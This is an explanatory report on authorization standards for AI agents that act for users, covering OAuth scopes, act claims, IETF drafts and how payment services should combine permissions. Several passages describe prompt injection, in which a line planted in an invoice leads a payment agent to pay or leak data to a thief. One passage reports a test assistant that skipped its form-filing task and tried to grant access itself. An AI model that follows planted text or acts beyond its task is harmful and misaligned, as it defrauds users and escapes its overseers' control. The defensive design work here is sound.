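The draft's example is a payment of 5,000 pounds, with a challenge that lasts five minutes and a token that lasts two. Rosomakho and colleagues also recommend, but do not require, that the service accept such a token only once when repeating the action would do harm, as with a payment. This recommendation addresses the row of the table that an ordinary authorization_details object leaves to the company.

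The draft also gives Maya a more reliable description of what she is approving, because the description comes from the payments service. The application and the login server must not rely on the agent's version of it. DeCock points out that human approval in current systems often means a local question that the receiving service can't verify. For example, an assistant that has misread an invoice can ask Maya "Shall I pay the supplier?" in its chat window and then pay a stranger.

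The approval can also be specific to the agent. The service can put an act claim in the challenge to identify the party that attempted the payment. The login server must then take that party into account and tie the new token to it, so Maya's approval of payment-agent doesn't cover another agent that attempts the same payment.

The protection applies only when the service issues a challenge. If its rule covers only new accounts, a duplicate payment to a familiar account goes through on the original token. The service can send a challenge only if it knows the agent supports them, either because the agent has signalled support or because the service has learned of it some other way. With older agents, it must either refuse the payment or accept the token they already have. The login server also needs to reach Maya through a channel where the agent can't impersonate her. If the agent controls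 her browser and can press the approve button, the new token will record an approval she never gave.

Zehavi's draft has a lighter mechanism. The payments service returns an error called insufficient_authorization, along with the authorization details it requires, and the client includes them in an ordinary consent request. This reuses more of existing OAuth. But the details are unsigned, so the login server can't verify that they came from the service unchanged.

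### The IETF's work in 2026

The OAuth working group had adopted neither draft when it met in Vienna in July, though the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026) page for that meeting lists slides on both, as well as on attaching a policy language to OAuth. Both are individual drafts, which anyone can submit. Rosomakho and colleagues' draft expires on 27 December 2026 and Zehavi's on 5 January 2027. In overlapping work, Kahrer's *OAuth Client Challenge Protocol* (2026) has the login server interrupt a token request to ask the client for more evidence, such as a further credential.

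According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), a participant named George Fletcher told a meeting of the group on 1 June that he had found 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation. He said this was more than he could process, even though he had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find and evaluate them. He asked for a test that would show which drafts deserved attention. The meeting didn't produce one, but Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, one of the group's chairs, said that its existing documents would take priority and that he wanted to see people willing to implement and deploy the new ones.

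The participants also disagreed about how much has to change. Fletcher wanted a more capable way to represent agents than a sub claim with an act claim beside it. Dick Hardt, who edited the 2012 framework, said OAuth doesn't have the right foundation for what they need, and reported three deployments of a newer protocol called AAuth. Pieter Kasselman, a co-author of the challenge draft, distinguished short-term fixes for existing OAuth systems from an infrastructure replacement that could take nearly a decade.

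A draft charter that the IETF (2026) opened for comment until 31 May would explicitly task the group with developing ways to authorize automated agents that work for users, including across organizations. None of its three dated milestones covers scopes or authorization details. The closest is a specification for Transaction Tokens, which the group plans to submit to the steering group in December 2026. DeCock describes these as short-lived tokens that record who started a request, its purpose and its parameters as the request passes through one organization's own services.

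### How many prompts will Maya read?

Finer permissions could mean more interruptions for the user. If Maya's agent pays 40 invoices a week and she has to approve each one, she may well stop reading the requests after a few weeks, and one to pay a thief will look like all the others.

Chen and colleagues describe a different problem with consent. In their hypothetical example, Alice asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic, and on Tuesday she gets a prompt to grant parks.book and calendar.write. She can't see which park the assistant chose or whether there is a fee, and she can only grant or deny the request. Granting it, they write, "feels like signing a blank check". A hypothetical case can't show how often real people approve without reading. But Alice has received only one prompt, and it gives her too little information. An authorization_details object with the park's name and the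 price would help her without adding prompts.

They also describe the opposite failure, in which an agent takes a serious or irreversible step under an existing grant and nobody sees a prompt. Maya is in this position with payments.create, because her one approval on Wednesday morning also covers later payments. Fewer prompts take less of her attention, but here they come from a broader grant.

Some of the mechanisms above can reduce the number of prompts without broadening the grant. Because one authorization_details list can contain several objects of the same type, Maya could approve eight invoices on one screen, each with its own amount and account. Zehavi's draft lets a service return a reference that helps the client find a suitable token it already holds, sparing the user a second request. The draft excludes single-use tokens, so this wouldn't help with payments like Maya's. Rosomakho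 and colleagues let a policy give the approval, so the company could let a payment through when the invoice matches a purchase order and the supplier's account hasn't changed. If 38 of the 40 invoices pass that test, Maya gets two prompts that week.

Those two prompts can also be more informative, because the challenge has a field for the reason. "This supplier's bank account changed this morning" would tell Maya far more than an unfamiliar account number would. So the risk of too many prompts is a strong objection to asking Maya about every payment, but a much weaker objection to putting the amount and the payee in the token.

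The company still has to choose the rule carefully. If the payments service asks for approval only above 500 euros, a dishonest supplier who learns the figure can send several invoices for 480 euros each. The service would also need to check the total paid to each supplier.

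## How the receiving service decides what the agent may do

A scope, an expiry time or a 480-euro authorization_details object limits the agent only if the payments service enforces it. A token holder's effective authority is what the service actually lets the holder do. It depends on the token, Maya's own rights and any rules the company has made for its agents, but most of all on which of these the service checks.

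### Four rules for one token

Take the delegation token from the earlier exchange, with Maya in sub and payment-agent in act, and give it both of the scopes she approved on Wednesday morning. Suppose the company also has a policy for the agent, which says that payment-agent may read invoices and create payments of up to 500 euros, and do nothing else. The payments service then has three lists to work with:

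```
U   Maya's rights         read invoices
                          create payments up to 10,000 euros
                          approve colleagues' payments
                          edit suppliers' bank details

S   the token's scope     read invoices
                          create payments of any size

P   the agent's policy    read invoices
                          create payments up to 500 euros
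```

(The scope covers payments of any size because the string payments.create contains no amount.)

The service could combine the lists in at least four ways:

```
user's rights alone                  U
scope alone                          S
user's rights and scope              U ∩ S
user's rights, scope and policy      U ∩ S ∩ P
```

The sign ∩ means intersection, which keeps only what the lists have in common. Under the last rule, the agent can read invoices and create payments of up to 500 euros. Here is what all four rules do with particular requests:

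| The agent tries to | User's rights alone | Scope alone | User's rights and scope | User's rights, scope and policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay 480 euros | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay 9,000 euros | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay 15,000 euros | No | Yes | No | No |
| Approve a colleague's payment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Edit a supplier's bank details | Yes | No | No | No |
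| Delete a supplier, after the token gains the scope suppliers.delete | No | Yes | No | No |

If a service checks only Maya's rights, her consent doesn't limit the agent, which gets four kinds of access when she approved two. This can happen unintentionally, for example when a gateway in front of an old payments system verifies the token but passes on only the name "maya".

If the service checks only the scope, a token for an intern who has no payment rights would work as well as Maya's with the same scope, and the agent could create a 15,000-euro payment that Maya couldn't. Some companies might still choose this rule, because the login server can check a user's rights before it grants a scope. That check works for yes-or-no rights, but the scope string can't express Maya's 10,000-euro limit. And if Maya loses her payment rights at noon, a token issued at 11:59 still lets the agent create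 payments until it expires.

In the last row of the table, Maya's company doesn't let her delete suppliers. The login server may have no record of what each employee can do inside the payments service, so its consent screen could ask her to grant suppliers.delete anyway. If she clicks yes, a service that also checks her rights will still refuse to let the agent delete suppliers, but a service that checks only the scope will allow it, even though Maya can't delete them herself.

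Even where the extra scope has no effect at first, it can become a risk later. If Maya is promoted in December and gains the right to delete suppliers, an assistant that still holds a working refresh token from October gains that right the same day, with no new consent.

If the company's policy list had included only "payments up to 500 euros" and hadn't mentioned suppliers, the service would have to decide whether to allow what the list leaves out. The intersection gives the result in the table only if the service treats anything left out as forbidden.

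Different people usually write the three lists. Maya's employer sets her rights, Maya narrows them when she consents, and whoever manages the company's agents writes the policy. With an intersection, any of them can restrict the agent, but none can grant a permission that another withholds. The policy is the only list that the service can't look up without knowing which agent is calling.

### What the standards require

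The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework (Hardt, 2012) requires the receiving service to check that the token hasn't expired and that its scope covers the requested resource. A service that checks only Maya's rights therefore violates the standard. But this requirement doesn't mention the user's rights, so a service can meet it without checking them.

Bertocci's rules for JWT access tokens don't settle the matter either. None of the mandatory checks, such as those on the signature and expiry time, concerns Maya's rights or the act claim. When the token contains a scope, the rules recommend but don't require that the service use it "in combination with any other contextual information available". Maya's payment limit and the agent's 500-euro cap would both count as contextual information, so a service that applies the full intersection is following the recommendation. A service with no information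 beyond the scope is arguably following it too.

Bertocci also lets a login server write the user's groups, roles and entitlements into the token. This saves the service a lookup, but it creates an easy mistake. Maya's token could look like this:

```
"sub": "maya",
"scope": "payments.create",
"roles": ["purchasing-manager"]
```

A programmer who sees the role might let the agent do everything a purchasing manager can do, including editing bank details, which the token's scope was meant to rule out. Bertocci describes these claims as going beyond OAuth's delegation scenarios and supplies no standard vocabulary for roles or entitlements, so each company has to decide what they mean when a token also carries a scope.

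The one rule about actors is in the token exchange specification by Jones and colleagues, which requires a service to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when making access control decisions. The rule's main purpose is to exclude earlier actors when several agents have handled a task. It doesn't specify how the current actor should affect the decision, so a service that reads payment-agent in the act claim and then treats the agent exactly like Maya doesn't obviously violate it.

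Together, the three documents permit the full intersection but don't require it. They also give Maya's company no way to tell, from the token or the standard response, which rule a service applies.

### When the service ignores the actor

Suppose a forged invoice leads the agent to request a payment of 9,000 euros using its delegation token. A payments service that reads the act claim applies the policy for payment-agent and refuses, because the amount exceeds the 500 euro limit. Another service reads only sub and scope. It checks that Maya may pay up to 10,000 euros and that the token covers payments, then sends the money and records that Maya made the payment.

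Both services received the same delegation token, but at the second it worked as impersonation, because that service took the caller to be Maya.

The problem produces no error message. The payment succeeds, the signature is valid, and an administrator who decodes the token will find payment-agent in the act claim, where it should be. A company could test for the problem by creating an agent whose policy forbids everything, giving it a token for a user with full rights, and having it attempt a one-euro payment. If the payment goes through, the service isn't using the act claim.

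The actor's name can also get lost on the way to the receiving service. Some services rely on introspection. Jones and colleagues define how the login server's answer can name the actor, but they don't require the server to include the name. A gateway can also read the act claim correctly and then omit the claim when calling the system behind it.

If a service ignores the actor, the login server can apply the agent's policy before it issues the token. It could refuse to issue payments.create to payment-agent and issue only a narrower scope, such as payments.create.under500. Any OAuth service should already be checking the scope. An authorization_details object would be more exact, but a service too old to read the act claim probably can't read that either. This approach limits the agent's payments, but the service's record would still name only Maya.

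### A proposed best practice

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires more of the receiving service. Six people from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta wrote this Internet-Draft. The July version describes how to combine existing standards and doesn't propose a new protocol. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software that needs its own identity and credentials.

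In the draft, the token names the agent in client_id and the user in sub. The receiving service must use both names, "along with other claims in the access token", to decide whether to allow a request. It can also consult the company's other authorization systems, such as one that grants rights by role. This comes close to the intersection of all three lists, but the draft doesn't specify how the service must use the names, so it doesn't state that the agent's authority can never exceed the user's.

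Identifying the agent by client_id is awkward in Maya's case. Kasselman and colleagues assume that the agent is the OAuth client, but payment-agent runs behind an assistant application, so her token has invoice-assistant in client_id and payment-agent in act. A service that looks up the policy for invoice-assistant won't find a 500-euro cap that the company filed under payment-agent. A company could avoid this by registering each agent as its own client, or by having its services check both claims. The draft also conflicts with McGuinness's rule that client_id never identifies the actor.

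For platforms that run many agents for each customer, Carleton of Anthropic proposes in *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) that each agent get its own identifier, which the platform never reassigns to another agent. Without separate identifiers, a policy for "the platform's agents" would have to suit both Maya's invoice agent and her colleague's travel agent.

Kasselman and colleagues also have requirements for the moments before and after the service's decision:

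- The language model must not have access to the agent's credentials, so that planted text can't trick it into revealing them.
- A user's click in the assistant's own window doesn't count as authorization. The agent has to turn it into an approval from the login server, for example through a message to the user's phone.
- When a service learns that someone has withdrawn or reduced a right, it must enforce the change without undue delay and stop relying on cached decisions. This would help with the rights Maya loses at noon.
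- Audit records must include the agent, the user it acts for (if any), the requested action and the decision. A payments service that logs only "maya" doesn't meet this requirement.

The draft leaves out the agent's policy. Kasselman and colleagues advise against standardizing a policy format within their framework because they consider policies too dependent on each company's risks and regulations. They also exclude the step that turns a plain-language task into a list of required permissions. So the company would write its 500-euro cap in its own notation, and an outside service would have no standard way to receive it.

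In April, Otsuka and colleagues described Kasselman and colleagues' draft as an individual submission whose security section still read "TODO Security". The July version refers readers to the security advice in each standard it combines. The IETF's WIMSE group, which works on identities for software, has since adopted the draft, and in September the IETF's tracker showed that a group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced it. Adoption means the group will work on the text, which is still not a standard.

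### An assistant that skipped the form

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, describes an agent that exceeded its task. His team was testing an assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and called the endpoint that changes permissions, trying to grant the access itself, though no one had told it to and it wasn't under attack.

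This is a single anecdote, and Vuppala doesn't name the model, say how often it happened or report how the endpoint responded. It still shows that an agent can request more than its task requires without a malicious instruction.

What the assistant may do depends on whose rights it uses. Vuppala gives the example of Emily, a hypothetical employee who wants to view a dashboard but has no right to grant access to it. If the application checks Emily's rights, it refuses. If the assistant runs under a shared administrator account, which Vuppala calls the quick way to get a demo working, the application checks the administrator's rights and grants the access. The log then records the service account and omits Emily.

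Suppose the dashboard's owner, who has the right to grant access, asks the assistant to file a request for a colleague. A service that checks only the user's rights would let the assistant grant the access itself, without anyone's approval. A narrow scope would prevent this, as would a policy that lets this assistant file requests but never grant them.

Vuppala puts the limit in the application. When Emily confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. The record expires if nobody uses it, and the request system accepts a matching submission only once. If the connection fails after the submission, an identical retry returns the original tracking number and doesn't create a second request. (A similar record would let Maya's agent retry a payment safely after a timeout.)

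A separate service holds the credential for changing permissions, and the agent never sees it. Once the approver has signed off, that service reads the account, dashboard and access level from the approved record and ignores anything the agent sends about them. It also checks again that Emily is eligible, because she might have moved to another team since she asked.

Vuppala recommends testing Emily's request in three ways before launch: along the approval path, with the agent attempting a direct grant, and with a timeout after the request is saved. The direct attempt should leave Emily's permissions unchanged. It would also catch a service that ignores the actor, but only if the test user has the right to grant access. Emily lacks that right, so the application would refuse the grant under the user's-rights rule whether or not it ignores the actor.

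### The confused deputy

Vuppala warns of a confused deputy, a program with real privileges that someone steers into using them for the wrong party. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. In the story, a company called Tymshare sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output.

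The compiler also kept statistics on how customers used the programming language. According to EPFL's summary of the case, the compiler stored these in a file called (SYSX)STAT, so the operators gave it permission to write to the SYSX directory. The billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. One customer gave (SYSX)BILL as the name of the debugging file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

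UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, points out that the compiler had two sources of authority, the customer's and its own. The check passed because the system didn't distinguish between them. Hardy's remedy was capabilities, which are references to files that also carry permission to use them. If the customer had needed to supply a capability for the debugging file, the attack would have failed, because the customer didn't have one for the billing file.

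The service account from earlier, finance-bot, has the same weakness as the compiler, because Maya can use it to exceed her own payment limit. The receiving service can prevent this by allowing only what both the account and Maya are authorized to do.

But a strict intersection can block access that an agent needs. Hardy's compiler had to write to a statistics file that its customers weren't allowed to change. A payment agent might similarly need to check a list of suspected fraudsters that Maya may not read, and a strict intersection would prevent it. The agent could instead use its own token to check the list and Maya's token to make the payment, since a single token that combined both authorities would recreate the compiler's problem.

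Prompt injection is harder to deal with, because there may be only one authority involved. Compare two requests that could reach the payments service on Wednesday, one because Maya asked for the payment and one because of a line hidden in an invoice:

| | Maya's instruction | The planted line |
|---|---|---|
| sub | maya | maya |
| act | payment-agent | payment-agent |
| scope | payments.create | payments.create |
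| Amount | 480 euros | 480 euros |
| Account | The supplier's | The thief's |

Every rule in the earlier table allows both payments because Maya may make them, the scope covers them, and they're under the agent's cap. Checking whether Maya has the right to pay doesn't help, since the thief is using her authority through her agent. Only the account number differs, and neither the scope nor the policy specifies which account she meant.

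Otsuka and colleagues make the same point about OAuth 2.1, which confirms that a token is valid and has the right scopes but doesn't stop an attacker's text from directing an authenticated agent to the wrong target. They also list weaknesses in MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools. An agent that signs in to an MCP server can reach every tool the server offers, the tools share the server's privileges, and a tool call carries no verifiable link to the consent that justified it. The payments service would need that link to tell the two requests apart.

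Narrow authority still greatly limits the damage. If the agent had all of Maya's rights, the planted line could make it change the supplier's bank details and divert every later payment that relies on them. If the agent were limited to what both her rights and the scope allow, the line could still set off the 3-million-euro run of payments described earlier, which the 500-euro cap would reduce to 150,000 euros. An authorization_details object that names the supplier's account would exclude payments to the thief's account. It ties the permission to a particular target, as a capability does for a file.

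If Maya tells the agent to pay whatever is due, though, no one has named the account to pay, so a model that reads strangers' documents chooses it. A thief could also steal information by planting an instruction in one of those documents. The agent might then read Maya's other invoices and copy their contents into the reference text of a one-euro payment to the thief's account. Maya approved both reading invoices and creating small payments.

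Kasselman and colleagues require that credentials be kept away from the model. The model then can't reveal a token, but injected text can still lead it to choose a payment, and the software around it will attach the token. Songbo Bu (2026), commenting on the draft on the WIMSE mailing list, favours separating the component that plans from the one that uses the credential. If injected text misdirects the planning component, the other still enforces a narrower policy.

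In Maya's case, that component could also compare the payee with what she typed, because it runs inside the assistant, where her instruction is available. The payments service would have to trust the result, since an ordinary token doesn't show that the comparison took place. Kasselman and colleagues list confused-deputy behaviour among the misuse patterns that monitoring systems should detect by comparing records from agents, tools and services. For a 480-euro transfer, those records may not be available until the money has gone.

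## The 2025 proposals for agents acting on a user's behalf

The consent screen that Maya saw on Wednesday morning named the assistant application but not payment-agent. The agent's name was added to her token later, during an exchange she never saw between the assistant and the login server. If she told an auditor that she had never heard of payment-agent, the company would have no record showing otherwise.

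Four documents from 2025 describe how a user can authorize a particular agent: a research paper, an Internet-Draft from the identity software company WSO2, a one-author extension to a login standard, and a white paper from the foundation behind that standard. They differ on who should sign the grant and where it should name the agent. None of them defines a field for an amount of money, such as Maya's 480 euros.

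### A grant the user signs

The earliest proposal is the January 2025 paper by South and colleagues. It builds on OpenID Connect, a standard that adds login to OAuth. When Maya logs in to an application this way, the login server issues an ID token, a signed statement of who she is, which is separate from the access token.

The paper leaves the ID token as it is and adds two more:

- An agent-ID token describes the agent. It can hold a bare identifier or a fuller account of the agent's capabilities, limitations and connections to other AI systems.
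- A delegation token authorizes the agent to act for the user. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance by including a hash of each (a short fingerprint that changes if the token changes). It should also say when it expires or where a service can check for revocation.

For Maya's invoice, the delegation token might contain the following. (South and colleagues don't define its fields, so this is only a sketch.)

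```
user         (hash of Maya's ID token)
agent        (hash of payment-agent's agent-ID token)
goal         pay invoice 2291
limits       480 euros, this supplier
expires      midnight on Friday
signature    Maya's
```

Maya logs in and registers payment-agent with the login server as her delegate, though the agent's vendor could do the registration in the background. She then signs the delegation token. When the agent presents its tokens, the payments service can check the two identity tokens with the login server and confirm that the delegation token refers to them.

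In ordinary OAuth, the login server signs the grant, and the payments service has to trust that the server asked Maya. If Maya signs it herself, a careless or compromised login server can't invent a grant in her name. The company could also show an auditor a grant that only her key could have signed.

But Maya then needs a key, and the payments service has to know which key is hers. South and colleagues don't explain how it would find out. The login server could put her public key in the ID token, but a compromised server could then substitute its own key, which removes much of the benefit. Also, if her private key is stored on the laptop where the agent runs and the agent can use it, the agent can sign its own grants.

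A user's signature doesn't prevent a grant from exceeding her authority, either. Maya could sign a token for 50,000 euros, so the payments service would still have to check her 10,000-euro limit. It would also have to apply the company's 500-euro cap on the agent, because the login server doesn't issue the token and can't apply the cap itself.

The paper is inconsistent about who issues the delegation token. Its main text says that the user issues and signs it, but an appendix suggests that the login server could issue it, using the agent's client identifier. The appendix's version is much closer to existing OAuth.

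South and colleagues connect the token to the law of agency, which governs when one party's acts bind another. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be responsible for an agent's acts that a reasonable outsider believed were authorized, even if the person never authorized them. South and colleagues argue that a verifiable grant would reduce the need to rely on appearances. A supplier who could read "480 euros" in the token would have trouble claiming that a 9,000-euro order looked authorized. They acknowledge that it is still uncertain how courts will treat AI agents. The one recent case they cite, in which Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, involved a company's own system, not an agent acting for a customer.

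### Tasks and resources

South and colleagues distinguish two ways to fill in the "limits" line in the sketch. Task scoping specifies which actions or workflows the agent may carry out, such as drafting a financial report. Resource scoping specifies which data, APIs and tools the agent may use or change. For Maya, "pay the supplier what we owe" limits the task, and "create payments at the payments service, to this account number" limits the resources.

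The task limit is closer to what Maya means, but a payments service can't enforce it without working out what the company owes. Resource limits are easier to enforce because a company can list and group its resources, and ordinary software can check each request against the list and get the same answer every time. The paper therefore bases enforcement on resource limits and treats task instructions as guidance for the model. If planted text tricks the model, the resource limits still apply. They also work the same way whether Maya delegates to an AI agent or a script, and they fit the access control systems companies already run.

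The paper refers to structured policy languages such as XACML, an XML format for access rules. It acknowledges that such policies get long, need rewriting for each environment, and work poorly for open-ended tasks.

They also say that controlling resources prevents "many" unwanted tasks. A resource rule blocks tasks that need a resource that isn't on the policy's list, but it doesn't block misuse of a listed resource. If Maya's policy lists the payments service but no account number, it allows a 480-euro payment to a thief.

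Few users will write XACML, so the paper proposes three steps from a plain sentence to a policy:

1. The user writes an instruction. In the paper's example, the agent may read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but may not open the financial folders.
2. A language model translates this into a formal policy, which lists the projectAlpha resources and denies access to a folder called financials2023.
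3. The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary, and approves it.

From then on, ordinary software enforces the policy, and it no longer matters how the agent interprets the original sentence.

Even a simple access policy can fail when a project changes. Suppose a colleague adds a folder called budget2027 to projectAlpha in January. If the policy allows access to everything in the project except one named folder, the agent can read the new budget. If the policy allows access only to listed resources, the agent can't open any new project files until the user updates the policy. South and colleagues call this problem contextual drift.

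They also warn that reviewers may miss translation errors, especially in long policies, and that an attacker could manipulate the model into writing a broader policy than the user intended. Keeping the scoping instructions separate from the ordinary conversation makes such manipulation less likely, but the translation step still gives attackers a new target.

The paper usefully suggests that a system can ask the user about any resource the policy neither approves nor forbids. A service can then avoid allowing or refusing everything unlisted, although a short policy would produce a lot of prompts.

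### When the limit is what the agent can process

Neither kind of scoping covers the limit in South and colleagues' telemedicine example, described earlier. The physician's agent could read only text, so its diagnosis left out a specialist's video.

The agent stayed within its permissions and had access to the video, but it reads only text, so its diagnosis was as incomplete as if the portal had withheld the video. More access wouldn't have helped. An act claim naming the agent wouldn't have helped much either, because the portal couldn't tell from a name that the agent reads only text. McGuinness's ai_agent label wouldn't show this limitation, since it also fits agents that can watch videos.

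The portal had no description of the agent's abilities, and the agent-ID token has room for one. If the token had described the agent as "text only", the portal could have asked for a human to review the video, which is the remedy the paper proposes. The portal would need a rule for this, though, and the vendor would have to keep the description accurate. A service can enforce a permission by refusing a request, but it can't enforce a description of an ability that way and may have to trust the vendor.

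The paper discusses the example under a heading that joins "communicating limitations" to "restricting scope". However, an agent without permission gets an error, whereas an agent without an ability may return an answer that looks complete. If payment-agent can't read scanned attachments, it might pay Maya's supplier 480 euros even though an attached credit note had reduced the bill to 300 euros. Her rights, the token's scope and the agent's policy would all allow the payment.

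### A consent screen that names the agent

South and colleagues describe what a delegation should contain, but not the messages that would create it. In May 2025, Senarath (2025) proposed in *OAuth 2.0 Extension* that the agent be added to the ordinary consent flow. In the latest version, from August, Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) argue that token exchange has no built-in way to ask a user, in the browser, to approve a particular agent, and that it doesn't specify how the client gets the user's token.

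In Maya's case, the August version works like this:

1. Payment-agent tells the assistant application that it needs to act for Maya, and gives its identifier.
2. The assistant tries the request at the payments service, which refuses because the token is missing, invalid or too narrow.
3. The assistant sends Maya's browser to the login server with the usual consent request plus a new parameter, `requested_actor=payment-agent`.
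4. The login server checks that it recognizes the agent and authenticates Maya. It may then show her a screen with the assistant's name, the agent's name and the scopes.
5. If she agrees, the server issues an authorization code and ties it to Maya, the assistant and payment-agent.
6. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token. It must also send an actor_token, which is the agent's own credential.
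7. The server checks that the agent in the actor_token is the one that Maya approved. If another agent's credential turns up, the request fails.

The access token then contains these claims, among others:

```
"sub":   "maya",
"azp":   "invoice-assistant",
"scope": "invoices.read payments.create",
"act":   { "sub": "payment-agent" }
```

The azp (authorized party) claim identifies the client. Under the draft, tokens should follow Bertocci's format, which requires client_id, but the draft's sample has azp instead.

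The login server signs this grant, and the act claim names the agent, as in a delegation token from token exchange. Here, though, Maya can see the agent's name before she agrees. With may_act, the company could authorize payment-agent to use her rights without showing her the name.

The draft doesn't guarantee that the user will see which agent is requesting access. Its abstract promises "explicit user consent", but its detailed rules only state that the server MAY display a consent screen and that the screen SHOULD identify the agent. A server could skip the screen and still comply.

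Maya would also have to guess what an agent does from its name, which in the draft's example is actor-finance-v1. If the vendor later put a different model behind the same identifier, her consent would still apply.

The draft adds no limits on the agent. It uses the ordinary scope strings, and no rule narrows them when an agent makes the request. Maya would know that payment-agent was going to act for her, but payment-agent could still create 10,000-euro payments at a service that applies only her own limit. A service has to check the act claim only if the resource "requires action on behalf of a specific Actor", so other services can ignore the agent's name.

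The new parameter can also fail without an error. Under Hardt's 2012 framework, a login server ignores request parameters it doesn't recognize. If the assistant sends requested_actor to a server that doesn't support the draft, Maya gets the old consent screen and the assistant gets a token without an act claim. The assistant may not detect that the claim is missing.

The actor_token also doesn't prove to the login server that payment-agent took part. The assistant sends the token, so it proves only that the assistant had a valid credential for payment-agent. The draft doesn't specify how agents obtain and protect these credentials.

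The proposal changed a good deal after its first version:

| | Version 00, May 2025 | Version 02, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter naming the agent | requested_agent | requested_actor |
| Agent's credential | agent_token | actor_token |
| Exchanging the code | A new grant type for agents | The standard authorization code grant |
| Start of the flow | The client sends the user to the login server | A refusal by the receiving service can start it |
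| Kind of actor | The sample act claim includes the value APPLICATION_AGENT | The sample act claim holds only an identifier |
| Revocation | Five events that could end a grant, and a duty to be able to check for revocation | The receiving service checks whether the token has been revoked |

Most of these changes were already in version 01, which Senarath and Dissanayaka dated 8 May. It had the new parameter names, the standard grant and the option to start from a refusal. Using the standard grant reduces what has to be built into login servers.

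The last two rows show features that the August version removed. The first version's sample token had a label that suggested the actor was software, although the draft never defined the label. The first version also listed the shutdown of the agent's identity as a revocation event. A company that discovers that payment-agent has been paying thieves would want shutting down the agent's identity to cancel every token naming it.

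The IETF's tracker lists the draft under Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025), using Senarath's first name. The draft was an individual submission, last revised on 25 August 2025. The tracker marks it as expired and archived, but expiry alone isn't evidence that the working group rejected the idea.

### An extension with a rule about scope

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) is a preprint by one author, though its title looks like that of a finished standard. It proposes new claims for the ID token, which the login server issues and signs.

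The agent is the subject of the token, and the user appears in a claim called delegator_sub. For Maya, the main claims would be:

```
"sub":            "payment-agent",
"delegator_sub":  "maya",
"agent_type":     "assistant",
"agent_model":    "(the model's name)",
"agent_provider": "(the vendor)"
```

This reverses token exchange and the WSO2 draft, where sub names Maya. A service that reads only sub treats an agent with the WSO2 token as Maya and gives it her rights. Given this token, the same service looks for an account called payment-agent. If there isn't one, the request fails, which is inconvenient but safe. If there is one, the agent uses its own rights, and the service never applies Maya's limit.

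The token always includes the agent's model and provider, which other proposals would reveal only to services that need them. It can also include evidence that the agent's software is genuine and unaltered.

This is the only one of the four documents with a firm rule about how much authority an agent may receive. Its delegation_chain claim lists each delegation, with the party that granted the authority, the party that received it, the time and the scope. The scope of each delegation MUST be a subset of the scopes that the delegating party holds. The receiving service must check this and six other things, including the order of the delegations and whether it trusts each issuer.

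Nagabhushanaradhya calls this scope reduction, but the rule only prevents an agent from receiving more than the user holds. A set is a subset of itself, so Maya could pass on everything she has without breaking the rule.

The first step is also hard to check. The payments service can compare an agent's scope with the scope in the previous step, but no step comes before Maya's, so the token doesn't show what she is allowed to do. She has rights inside the payments service rather than scopes, and the service would have to look those up or trust the login server to have done so.

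Comparing scopes is difficult even in the paper's own example, where a user grants an email agent the scopes "email calendar" and that agent passes "calendar:view" to a scheduling agent. The paper calls this a strict subset, but a program that only compares strings won't find "calendar:view" in the original list. The service has to know that "calendar" includes "calendar:view". Lodderstedt and colleagues found the same obstacle with authorization details.

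The sample token for the email agent is also ambiguous. Its delegation chain grants "email profile calendar", while its agent_capabilities claim lists email:read, email:draft and calendar:view. According to the paper, the capabilities allow fine-grained authorization decisions. A service that relies on the chain might therefore let the agent send email, while one that relies on the capabilities would let it only read and draft. The telemedicine example needed a statement of what the agent can process, but these entries read more like permissions.

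The chain and delegation_constraints, where a user could set time limits or restrict resources, are both optional. A token without a chain still names the agent and the user, but the subset rule can't be applied to it. The sample is an ID token whose audience is client_123, which looks like an application rather than a service that holds data. The payments service should reject a token addressed to a different recipient, so it isn't clear how the agent would use this one there.

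### What the white paper means by delegation

In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published the white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, with Tobin South as lead editor. The paper recommends that "user impersonation by agents should be replaced by delegated authority" (South, 2025), but it doesn't define a protocol. Otsuka and colleagues credit the foundation with on-behalf-of flows that replace impersonation, although the white paper refers readers to the WSO2 draft for the flow itself.

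The recommendation is not an independent assessment of the earlier proposals. South led the January paper, and Nagabhushanaradhya and Dissanayaka are among the white paper's authors. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab presents both papers as part of Loyal Agents, its project with Consumer Reports.

OAuth treats who is acting and how much the agent may do as separate questions, but the white paper's account of delegation combines them. Its glossary defines delegated authority as a user's explicit grant to an agent "with a specific, limited scope". The flow it recommends produces a token with two identities, which establishes who is acting but not how much the agent may do. A company could adopt the WSO2 flow, request payments.full, and believe it had followed the advice. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) more clearly separates identity binding, which establishes who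 acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority passed on.

The white paper also allows the agent to be named in either the act claim or the azp claim. But azp identifies only the client, so it has the same weakness as client_id, and Maya's first token would already meet the paper's goal for the industry.

The paper describes today's OAuth as adequate when an agent works alongside its user inside one organization. Maya's situation roughly fits that description, except for the outside vendor, but a forged invoice can still misdirect her agent.

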